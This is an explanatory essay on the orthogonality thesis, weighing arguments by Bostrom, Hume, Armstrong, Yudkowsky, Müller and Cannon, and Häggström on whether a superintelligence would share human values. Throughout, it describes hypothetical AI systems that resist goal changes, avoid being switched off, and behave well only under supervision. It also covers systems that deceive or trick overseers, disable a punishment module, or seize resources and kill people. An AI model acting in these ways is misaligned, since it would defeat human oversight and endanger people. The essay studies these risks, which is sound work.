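# The orthogonality thesis and whether a superintelligence would share human values

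## The question and the terms it needs

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. Each point on the graph is a possible mind, and a mind's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. If the thesis is true, a machine much more intelligent than any person could reason superbly about how to achieve its goals even if those goals conflict with what people want or value. Researchers call a machine with such goals misaligned.

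The standard illustration of the thesis appeared before the thesis had its name. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Well-meaning programmers might produce one through a bad mistake in designing its goals. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This machine, now called the paperclip maximiser, would not hate people. The danger, according to *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, is that human bodies consist of atoms that could go into paperclips, so leaving people alive would mean fewer paperclips. The goal is deliberately dull. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains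 that nobody is likely to build such a machine, and that paperclips carry little of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning wars.

The natural objection is that a machine this clever would see that its goal is pointless or wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), notes that the maximiser would have mastered human moral philosophy more completely than any human, since that would help it to deceive people, but would never use this learning to question its goal of making paperclips. Aaronson accepts that such a mind is possible, since some brilliant and widely read people now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that when a mind's goals are so out of keeping with its intelligence, something has usually caused the mismatch.

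Another version of the objection, about understanding rather than worth, is that a machine able to outwit the human race ought to be able to work out what a simple request meant. Suppose programmers tell a machine to make people happy, and it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces because happy people smile. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with earlier critics who see no sign of intelligence in that, let alone superintelligence.

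### Intelligence, superintelligence and two kinds of goal

Whether the orthogonality thesis holds depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom's 2012 paper uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) similarly defines intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Both definitions leave open what the goals are. This is a choice of definition, and a reader who thinks real intelligence includes good judgement about what is worth wanting will find the thesis false from the start. Bostrom uses the narrower sense because anyone trying to predict what a machine will do needs to know how well it can plan, and a machine that falls short of some richer ideal of rationality could still be very powerful.

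A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Bostrom also excludes the scientific community, which can do what no single person can but is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect; nobody can hold a conversation with it, for example. His 2003 definition lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. This could make good values part of the definition, since an agent that is wise in the ordinary sense would not turn the universe into paperclips. His 2012 definition avoids this problem by referring only to means and ends.

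An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal, while a final goal is something it pursues for its own sake. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an example that shows the difference in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises says that he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful, but asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Exercise is an instrumental goal for him, and avoiding pain is a final one. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but that chain also has an end, because something must be desirable on its own account if anything is to be desirable at all.

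### Hume on reason and ends

Hume concluded that people do not get their ultimate ends by reasoning. His fuller argument is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that people reason in two ways, by proving things about ideas, as in mathematics, and by learning from experience what causes what. Neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will settle his debt, and if he cared nothing for debts or markets, the sum would not move him to act. Likewise, a person who is indifferent both to a cause and to its effect gains no motive from learning that they are connected. This is why Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

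On Hume's view, a desire can be unreasonable only in a loose sense, and only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or the person has chosen means that will not achieve the end. If the person has made neither mistake, reasoning has nothing to correct, even if, in Hume's example, he would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratch on his finger.

The paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's story fits this account because it wants only paperclips, for their own sake. If it wanted them because it believed they cured disease, learning that they don't would remove its reason to make them. But its goal doesn't depend on a false belief that greater intelligence could correct. Everitt and colleagues cite Hume on this point, arguing that a highly intelligent system would use its intelligence to reach its goals and would not conclude that they were pointless.

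Bostrom also argues that an agent deciding whether to alter its own goals has to judge the change by the goals it has now. A paperclip maximiser would foresee that turning itself into a lover of art would lead to fewer paperclips, which gives it a reason to stay as it is. For the same reason, he expects a machine that starts out friendly to remain so. He restricts the argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal at all, and AI systems' goals may be no more clearly defined. Aaronson observes that ChatGPT's goal could be helpfulness, or accurate prediction of the next word, or both, or neither, depending on the level of description.

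Hume thought that reason can influence desire. In one of his examples, a man who longs for a fruit stops longing for it once somebody convinces him that it tastes bad. Millican (2023), in *Hume*, warns that readers commonly misread the "slave" remark as meaning that reason is altogether powerless. Scholars also dispute whether Hume believed in practical reason at all, even about means. But on either reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he denies that reason can evaluate the ends people set themselves, and this denial supports the orthogonality thesis. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, and Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold without it.

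Hume thought that reasoning shows people which actions help others and which harm them, and that a feeling for the happiness of mankind makes people prefer the helpful ones. This complicates one of Aaronson's arguments. He points out that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and says it helped to abolish slavery and emancipate women. The history is good evidence that learning changes what humans do, but we can't tell from it whether learning created the concern for others or only informed a sympathy that people already had. A machine might begin with no such sympathy.

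### Knowing, complying and caring

The natural objection conflates three things that can occur separately: knowing what humans value, acting as they want, and caring about what they value. A good con artist knows what his victims value without caring about it. A bored employee follows the safety rules only while the inspector is in the building. A devoted friend cares a great deal and still gives the wrong advice.

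Hume used two cases to illustrate the gap between knowing and caring. Oedipus didn't know that the man he killed was his father, and better information would have stopped him. When Nero had his mother Agrippina killed, he knew all the circumstances and his relation to her, but Hume thought he lacked the feeling that would have held him back. The natural objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a paperclip maximiser is like Oedipus and would stop if it understood more. Defenders of the thesis think it could be like Nero and understand all the relevant facts without caring about them.

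Understanding human values no longer looks like the hard part for AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper critical of the case for AI catastrophe, draws on work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini to argue that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. This weakens the argument that a machine would cause disaster by following an instruction literally. It does less to weaken the argument that a machine could understand the instruction correctly and still want something else. In a note added in 2024 to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the warning about AI catastrophe, denied ever arguing that a superintelligence would have trouble understanding or predicting human values; his concern was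 how much it takes to get one to want them.

An AI's understanding of what people want may still be useful to its designers. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really intended by a request, so that they would not have to spell it out. More recently, *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* has defended plans in which developers let a system learn what people want and then make that its goal, while it is still too weak to resist. Under such plans, developers still have to make the system care about what people want, but its knowledge makes this easier.

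The difference between acting well and caring is harder to observe. Norm compliance is acting as a social norm requires, for whatever reason. Norm internalisation is treating the norm as binding for its own sake, even when breaking it would be beneficial and go unpunished. Both produce the same behaviour as long as following the norm serves the agent's other goals, so a long record of good conduct under supervision is not enough to distinguish them. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can. It might cooperate with people for years because cooperation gets it more decimals. If destroying the human species would then get it even more, its conduct would change at once, although its goal would stay the same.

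### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the case for worrying about a superintelligence looks like this:

1. High intelligence does not fix an agent's final goals.
2. Most final goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and to avoid interference.
3. A system with a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to take what it wants without effective resistance or punishment, can act on those reasons.
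4. Nothing else, such as moral insight or the need to trade, prevents it from doing so.

It follows that a superintelligence that gains such an advantage, and whose final goals leave people out, would probably take what people need and stop them from interfering. The orthogonality thesis is premise 1, and premise 2 is a version of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as survival. Müller and Cannon reduce the standard version of the argument to two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which humans lose control. Their version is shorter, but "lose control" has to cover most of the content of premises 2 to 4.

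The argument establishes less than some of its supporters want it to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cautiously concludes that if most possible goals favour some kind of conduct, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing a capable agent that it will behave otherwise. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, they assert that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone on Earth. To reach that conclusion from the four premises, one also needs a reason to think that present techniques will produce bad goals, since premise 1 shows only that intelligence will not rule them out.

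Critics dispute every premise. Against the first, Heylighen argues that language models learn human values and knowledge together, from the same text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in Quanta Magazine, objects that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that exists before someone gives it goals. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible, and that a machine can understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. But it argues that such a crude goal would not last in a mind that reflects, rebuilds itself and has competitors. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the essay expects the minds that win this competition to value intelligence itself rather than human welfare.

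Heylighen rejects premise 2 as well. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives to match; a language model produces text for other people and has no such drive to survive or dominate. The usual reply is that an agent with a long-term goal doesn't need a drive to survive, since it can work out that it will achieve more if it does. How many resources it would seek for the same reason depends on its circumstances. Bostrom himself allows that an agent may find further acquisition not worthwhile if it has no easy way to gather and use resources, or if it has rivals of similar strength.

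Rivals matter even more to premise 3. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rivals. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the opposite forecast, in which many AIs appear within a short time and none can overpower the rest. They all uphold existing law and property because each gains from the precedent. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls a decisive advantage the crux, since a machine with a foolish goal would need to win only once.

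Two separate hopes might lead someone to reject premise 4. The first is that a superintelligence would discover through reason what is right and act accordingly. Someone can accept premise 1, that skill at planning doesn't determine a mind's goals, and still expect such a capable mind to have moral insight too. This hope requires that moral truths exist for the machine to discover, and that discovering them would motivate it. Leonard Dung questions the second requirement in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, and if Hume was right, moral knowledge alone would not motivate the machine.

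The other hope is that a machine that has to bargain, sign contracts and earn a living among people would need their trust, and might have to adopt their norms to get it. Bostrom grants part of this. He says an agent whose partners can inspect its goals may have good reason to make keeping its promises a final goal. Yudkowsky doubts the economic part. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he notes that horses were sent to the glue factory once there were cars, despite the theory that both sides gain from trade. The two hopes also relate differently to premise 3. Moral insight, if it worked, would restrain even a machine that nobody could resist. But a machine needs trading partners less as its power grows, so a decisive advantage would remove this restraint unless the machine had by then come to hold the norms for their own sake.

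## The orthogonality thesis: what it claims and what supports it

Bostrom's thesis is that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". This wording is less likely to mislead than his graph, which might suggest that every goal is equally common at every level of intelligence, a claim he doesn't argue for.

He uses "in principle" to mean that the combinations are logically possible. He adds in a footnote that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might find it hard to give it a particular goal, whether a pointless one or one that respects people. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives. An agent also doesn't really have a goal unless the goal guides its decisions, which takes some processing power. And a mind that can alter itself and urgently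 wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Goals that do not fit every mind

Some critics think that exceptions like these refute the thesis. *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons that avoids places that are too hot or too cold. The worm has goals of a kind, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. In general, a mind can hold only goals that its model of the world can express, and the essay concludes that this kills the thesis "stone-dead". More intelligence wouldn't remove this limit entirely. An agent is always smaller than the world that contains it and has to compress what it knows, so some concepts will be too large even for a superintelligence.

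The worm would be a good counterexample if Bostrom had written "any" without "more or less", but he had already made an exception for small minds. A commenter on the essay replied that a goal too complicated to represent is one that is too hard to compute, which careful versions of the thesis also exclude. The example also doesn't support the hope that intelligence brings good values, because it shows that too little intelligence can rule out a goal, not that great intelligence can.

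The wish to be stupid comes closer to being a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, because it does seem to conflict with high intelligence. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He says an agent that wants to be much less capable won't stay capable for long, and it's hard to see how it could have become capable in the first place. But such an agent could still exist for a while. A programmer might install the wish in a finished superintelligence, which might then delay the change until it had made sure that nobody could reverse it. So the combination is unstable rather than impossible, which makes it a weaker objection to the thesis.

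In another of his examples, which is a stricter contradiction, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would become if it were more intelligent. Every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a Gödel statement, a true statement that the system cannot prove. If the agent became that being, it would be unable to prove the statement.

Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one whose description would fill five planets or that the agent would need twenty years to consult. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He leaves out lower levels of intelligence, arguing that one can always make an agent stupider. The example of the worm shows that this isn't quite right, since an agent made stupid enough would lose the concepts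 its goal requires. The mistake matters little here because the worry about AI concerns highly intelligent agents. The excluded goals are also peculiar ones, and the thesis still covers making paperclips, calculating pi and protecting human welfare. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines self-referential contradictions and several other objections, and finds none of them conclusive.

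### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom first considers the objection that enough intelligence might lead to certain beliefs, for instance about what is right, and that those beliefs might necessarily produce certain motives. The objection fails if Hume was right that belief never motivates anyone without a desire. Bostrom also describes three other ways the thesis could be true if Hume was wrong.

The orthogonality thesis could hold even if beliefs can motivate action. First, a strong enough standing desire could override the motivation a belief provides. A machine might come to believe that killing is wrong and feel some pull from that belief, yet have a stronger desire to make paperclips. Second, a mind could become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Third, a machine could be so unlike a human that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. A chess program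 finds strong moves by searching through positions and scoring them, and this works whether or not we describe the program as having beliefs about the board.

Bostrom offers these as possibilities and doesn't claim to have proved any of them. The appeal to standing desires would fail if a true moral belief always outweighed every desire. The appeal to alien minds works only if someone could build such a mind to pursue any goal they chose, which is close to the conclusion he wants to reach. Still, the objection succeeds only if a critic rules out all three possibilities and also refutes Hume.

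Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that an agent can be intelligent without being rational in a richer sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. He could, for example, schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays. A superintelligence with a pointless goal might be irrational in the same sense.

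Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach seems absurd because people know only human minds, which form a small cluster among all the minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, though their brains are nearly identical. Our sense of which goals are natural comes from human minds alone. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of absurdity, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence with such a goal could exist.

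### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong tries to make the positive case for the thesis. In an early draft, *General purpose intelligence*, his modest goal was that people who expect a clever enough AI to work out the right morality should have to argue for this instead of assuming it.

His argument begins with purely theoretical agents. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives simpler worlds more weight, and adjusts the weights as it makes observations. For each possible course of action, it averages the total reward it can expect across those worlds, and it chooses the course with the highest average. No real computer could do this, because the calculation is incomputable. *From AGI to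 ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI of this kind as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example of the calculation involved. On every turn, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a risky action with a reward of 2 but a one-half chance of ending the agent's existence before it collects. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so later rewards count for less. If the agent always plays safe, its expected total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If it always takes the risk, each reward is twice as large, but the chance of surviving to receive it halves every turn. The expected total is then 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3, so the safe policy is better.

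The arithmetic in this sum is the same whatever the rewards are for. A programmer could reward the agent for each paperclip it makes or for each life it saves. Armstrong therefore thinks the thesis holds for ideal agents, since one can attach a reward to any goal whose achievement one can measure.

AIXI maximizes reward, so it would do just as well by seizing control of the reward signal and making no paperclips. Wyeth and Hutter have since extended it beyond rewards to any continuous utility function, roughly any way of scoring the agent's history where a long enough stretch of that history nearly determines the score, and proved that a best policy exists for each such function. But the scores still depend only on the agent's actions and observations, so a goal about paperclips it will never observe remains hard to express.

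AIXI also may not deserve its reputation as the best possible agent. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice of starting weights can prevent it from ever learning to act optimally. But this fault lies in its initial beliefs and gives no advantage to kind goals over cruel ones.

To extend the argument from theoretical agents to physically possible ones, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like designer some goal G and asking it to build a machine that could really exist and would achieve G. If the designer could succeed, then a highly intelligent machine with goal G is physically possible, even though the designer itself is not. Someone who denies that such a machine is possible has to say that the designer would fail despite its unlimited intelligence and resources. They also have to say that a strongly motivated human society would fail after a million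 years of trying, that neither evolution nor training by rewards could ever produce such a machine, and that a rich society determined to achieve G for itself could not do so. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

The list is weaker than its length suggests because, as he acknowledges, all these consequences follow from the same original denial. The society example also has a gap. He suggests that a threat from some powerful being might motivate the society, but people who pursue G under threat want it only as a means to survival. It takes a further argument to show that a mind could pursue G equally well for its own sake.

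Armstrong next considers AI at the human level. If a design keeps the goal in a separate component, a programmer could replace it. For other designs, Armstrong appeals to the variety of human beings. Among scientists alone, he contrasts the humanitarian Darwin with the vindictive Newton and with Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a terrorist. He argues that if humans could build a human-level AI at all, they could give it any goal that some human has had, most obviously by copying that person's brain.

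Armstrong extends the range of possible goals with a thought experiment about a man who will carefully file papers or walk dogs if someone holds a gun to his head and demands it. Suppose engineers built the equivalent of both the gunman and his victim into one machine. A simple module measures paperclip production and, whenever it falls, punishes the rest of the system, which is as intelligent as a human and fears punishment. Armstrong counts the whole machine as an agent whose goal is paperclips, since under his informal definition an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. One could object that the frightened part still cares only about avoiding punishment. That objection changes predictions of the machine's behavior only if the frightened part finds a way to disable the module, as one would expect a more intelligent part to do.

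He acknowledges that superintelligence is the hardest case, because the process that produces it might be unable to reach some goals. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. Under incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence built by humans could have. Under convergence, all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, even if their designers knew this would happen and did everything they could to prevent it. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

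His most interesting argument here involves an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask what each possible action would lead to and then choose the action that best served G. Together the two would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. So anyone who denies the thesis has to deny that oracles are possible, although every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. His full list of what a denier must accept is:

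- For some goal G, a being that has G and can build a superintelligence still can't build one that shares G.
- No accident or error in design would produce G either.
- Nobody can build an oracle or put a superintelligence's planning ability to a different use.
- A superintelligence will always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
- Designers can make an algorithm that acts in a certain way if they leave it running afterwards, but not one that acts the same way if they are going to switch it off.
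- An AI will always come to care about the real world for its own sake.
- No other trick for constraining a superintelligence's goals will work.

The item about switching off refers to a scenario in which a kind superintelligence agrees to serve G for one day in return for something wonderful afterwards. Its designers could record what that day's work involved, then run new copies through the same day, turning each one off before it received its reward.

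Armstrong makes convergence look very unlikely, though he concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker. His argument about oversight is also hard to reconcile with the usual reasons for fearing AI. Many people who accept the thesis think that a sufficiently powerful machine would trick any overseers, and he says himself that the argument fails for a "fantastically superhuman" system. The most important limitation is that he argues only against the view that good goals, or any particular goals, are inevitable. Nothing on the list rules out superintelligences having a strong tendency towards kindness that designers could overcome only by working hard against it.

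### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky's argument links pursuing a goal as a means to pursuing it for its own sake. It appears in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. He imagines aliens offering a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. Pursuing this goal would pose no special intellectual difficulty. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for plans that produced a lot of them. They would also grow food, do science and maintain the factories, since all of these would help.

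Suppose one agent plans paperclip production because it is paid to, and another does the same calculations but acts on the answers because it wants paperclips. A critic who thinks only the paid agent could plan well has to identify an ability that it would lose without the payment. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a newer version of this argument with tiny titanium cubes. A parent who had to sell cubes to feed a family wouldn't stop because cubes are boring, and neither would a machine whose actions follow its calculations about cubes.

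Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that has that goal. The strong form is that wanting the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the task itself, so the agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself. An agent's failure at an impossible task, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, would not be evidence against the thesis.

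The strong form could turn out to be false. According to Arbital, it would count against the thesis if an agent that wanted paperclips had special trouble keeping that goal as it improved itself, or designing successors that shared it. Yudkowsky expects no such trouble, because he agrees with Bostrom that an agent has reason to keep its goals.

This is the best argument for the thesis because it compares two agents with the same task to see what their different motives would change. Arbital also includes a much weaker argument, that there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips. The same reasoning would imply that some brilliant mind must believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and the entry concedes that a sceptic could fairly point this out. A commenter compares it to expecting some whole number to have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers.

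The argument from pay assumes that humans could plan just as well without their other motives. But the human who makes paperclips for money still has curiosity, friendships and a sense of what matters, and these may be part of what makes human planning good. Yudkowsky's answer is that an intelligent agent would know when curiosity was useful and would investigate things to make more paperclips later. That seems right for benefits the agent can identify, but it is less obvious for benefits nobody can foresee, which may be a large part of what curiosity is for.

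Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, raised a more precise doubt in the comments on Arbital. Yudkowsky had put 99% confidence in the thesis, which Christiano thought far too high if "arbitrarily intelligent" includes arbitrarily efficient. He suggested that a powerful mind might have to work constantly to stop its internal processes from multiplying for their own sake, and that a mind that wanted only to spread its own influence could save some of that effort. Alternatively, every part of a mind might have to reflect its goal to some extent, which would make complicated goals less efficient to pursue than simple ones.

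He did not expect the loss of efficiency to be decisive. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of about two. A project that is 5% less efficient still wins about 48% of the time. He also thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that an efficient mind couldn't have, so it may be bad for people if the strong form of the thesis is false.

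### Four claims under one name

Writers use the thesis, or phrases close to it, for at least four different claims:

1. A highly intelligent mind with a given goal could exist.
2. Such a mind could exist in every environment.
3. It would be as easy to build as a mind with any other goal.
4. People are likely to build it.

Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly that highly intelligent minds with almost any goal could exist. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that they could think as well as any other mind, but it leaves open how easy they would be to make. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use "strong" differently, for the claim that the thesis holds in every environment. They reject that claim because a machine among powerful rivals might change its own goals to win their trust. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* rejects the claim that crude goals would last, which it calls empirical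 orthogonality. Both papers' arguments are compatible with Bostrom's thesis as he words it.

The thesis's main defenders all believe that some goals are easier to build than others. *If Anyone Builds It* states that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine that counted sand than one with human-like values. He may have been right, but this is a claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

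Arguments that strange minds could exist are not evidence that people will probably build one. The name makes this common mistake easy, since "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated in statistics. People who make it reason that only a tiny part of the enormous range of possible goals is compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will almost certainly have a goal outside that part. This assumes the goal is drawn at random. Nearly all the sequences of letters a printing press can print are gibberish, yet most printed pages make sense because people choose what to print. Developers also choose what to aim for, although they have less control over the result than a printer does.

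Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. In context, this means that high intelligence rules out very few goals, but readers could easily take it to mean that intelligent agents are no more likely to have one goal than another. His arguments support only the first reading.

Critics sometimes make the reverse mistake of treating evidence that a kind of mind is unlikely as evidence that it is impossible. Heylighen calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is relevant to which minds are likely to arise, but it isn't much evidence that a mind with a different origin and a pointless goal couldn't exist.

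The first premise of the risk argument is only that high intelligence doesn't fix an agent's final goals. The argument doesn't require every goal to be possible, or all goals to be equally easy. But if only a designer like AIXI could build a dangerous superintelligence, nobody would have to worry about one. For the premise to matter in practice, the methods people can actually use must be able to produce both machines that share human values and machines that don't. Arbital calls this implementation dependence. It means people could succeed in building a superintelligence that cares about them, but if they made a mistake, its intelligence wouldn't correct the mistake.

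Yudkowsky and Soares base their further claim, that a superintelligence is likely to have bad goals, on how developers train AI. They argue that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model a little at a time to improve its results, most easily instils preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. They acknowledge in *If Anyone Builds It* that this point is separate from the orthogonality thesis.

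## Whether intelligence and goals can be separated

The arguments for the orthogonality thesis depend on the assumption that one could change a mind's goals without changing its intelligence. Several critics reply that the two aren't separable in real minds. Even if they are right, a superintelligence might not care about people, because its intelligence could shape its values without making them human.

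### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe depends on an ambiguity. They set it out as follows, and the brackets show which kind of intelligence they think each premise needs:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control (general intelligence).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (instrumental intelligence).
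3. Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. General intelligence is the whole range of human mental abilities, including the ability to think about which goals to have. Müller and Cannon accept both premises if each uses "intelligence" in a different one of these senses, but the conclusion then doesn't follow because the premises are about different things.

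Müller and Cannon argue that the argument fails even if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks false, since a person who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, yet it threatens nobody because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the problem its designers gave it and realise that it runs on a computer that people can switch off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may accept defeat in one battle to win the war.

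Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and realize that killing everyone would improve its chances, but that it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant to winning would fail to see the relevance of examining its goal.

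In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine takes every step in the story, from noticing the off switch to killing everyone, because it leads to more victories at Go. It needs much broader knowledge than AlphaGo has, but it uses all of that knowledge to find ways to win. The example of the general fits this reply better than its inventors intended, because she gives up a battle to win the war without ever asking whether the war is worth winning.

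Häggström also argues that the machine could consider whether killing everyone is bad, since people can. Whether it would come to believe this depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leading to fewer victories at Go", the claim is false, and greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false things. If it means "breaking more of the Ten Commandments", the machine would agree that killing everyone is bad but carry on, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

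In an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one reader tried to show what it would be like to understand a value without being moved by it. The reader imagined a man who knows for certain that he is living in a simulation among characters who feel nothing, and that every real person will be tortured forever unless white wins a particular game of Go. The man would gladly bribe whoever was playing black. He would understand the claim that an honest win is more honourable, but it wouldn't stop him.

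### Whether reflection must change a goal

A machine that can examine its final goal might have to revise it. Müller and Cannon consider four things that could prevent this: the machine might be unable to examine its goals, might never do so, might never change them as a result, or might change them but fail to act on the change. They reply to all four that people do examine their goals, sometimes change them, and act accordingly.

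Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could do whatever people can, and he leaves open how often it would choose to. But he thinks it would rarely change its final goal because, as Bostrom argues, it would judge any replacement by the goal it already had.

Häggström's exception is a machine under threat. A more powerful AI, which can read a paperclip maximiser's code, orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal. He notes that this depends on how the machine makes decisions, since one recent theory of rational choice seems to imply that it should refuse, so as to be the kind of agent that nobody gains by threatening.

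The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine built to make paperclips couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal, only as a goal to pursue until it found a worthier one. This makes his claim true by definition, so it doesn't show whether anyone will build a machine with a final goal in his sense. He concedes some circularity, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which his opponents could deny.

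The evidence from humans is weaker than Müller and Cannon suppose. In one of their examples, an adult playing chess with a young child steps back from the game and lets the child win. But the adult presumably already wanted the child to have fun when the game began. People have many goals that can conflict, and much of what we call reflection is weighing one goal against the others. A machine with only one final goal would have nothing to weigh it against. A machine with many goals, which probably better describes one that learned from human writing, might well revise some of them, but the outcome would depend on its other goals. So the ability to reflect doesn't force a mind to change its goals, although it makes change more likely when those goals conflict.

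Armstrong's appeal to ideal agents doesn't refute Müller and Cannon either. They point out that AIXI has no way to revise its reward function. AIXI's goal is stable because AIXI can't examine it, so that stability is little evidence about a mind that can examine its own goals.

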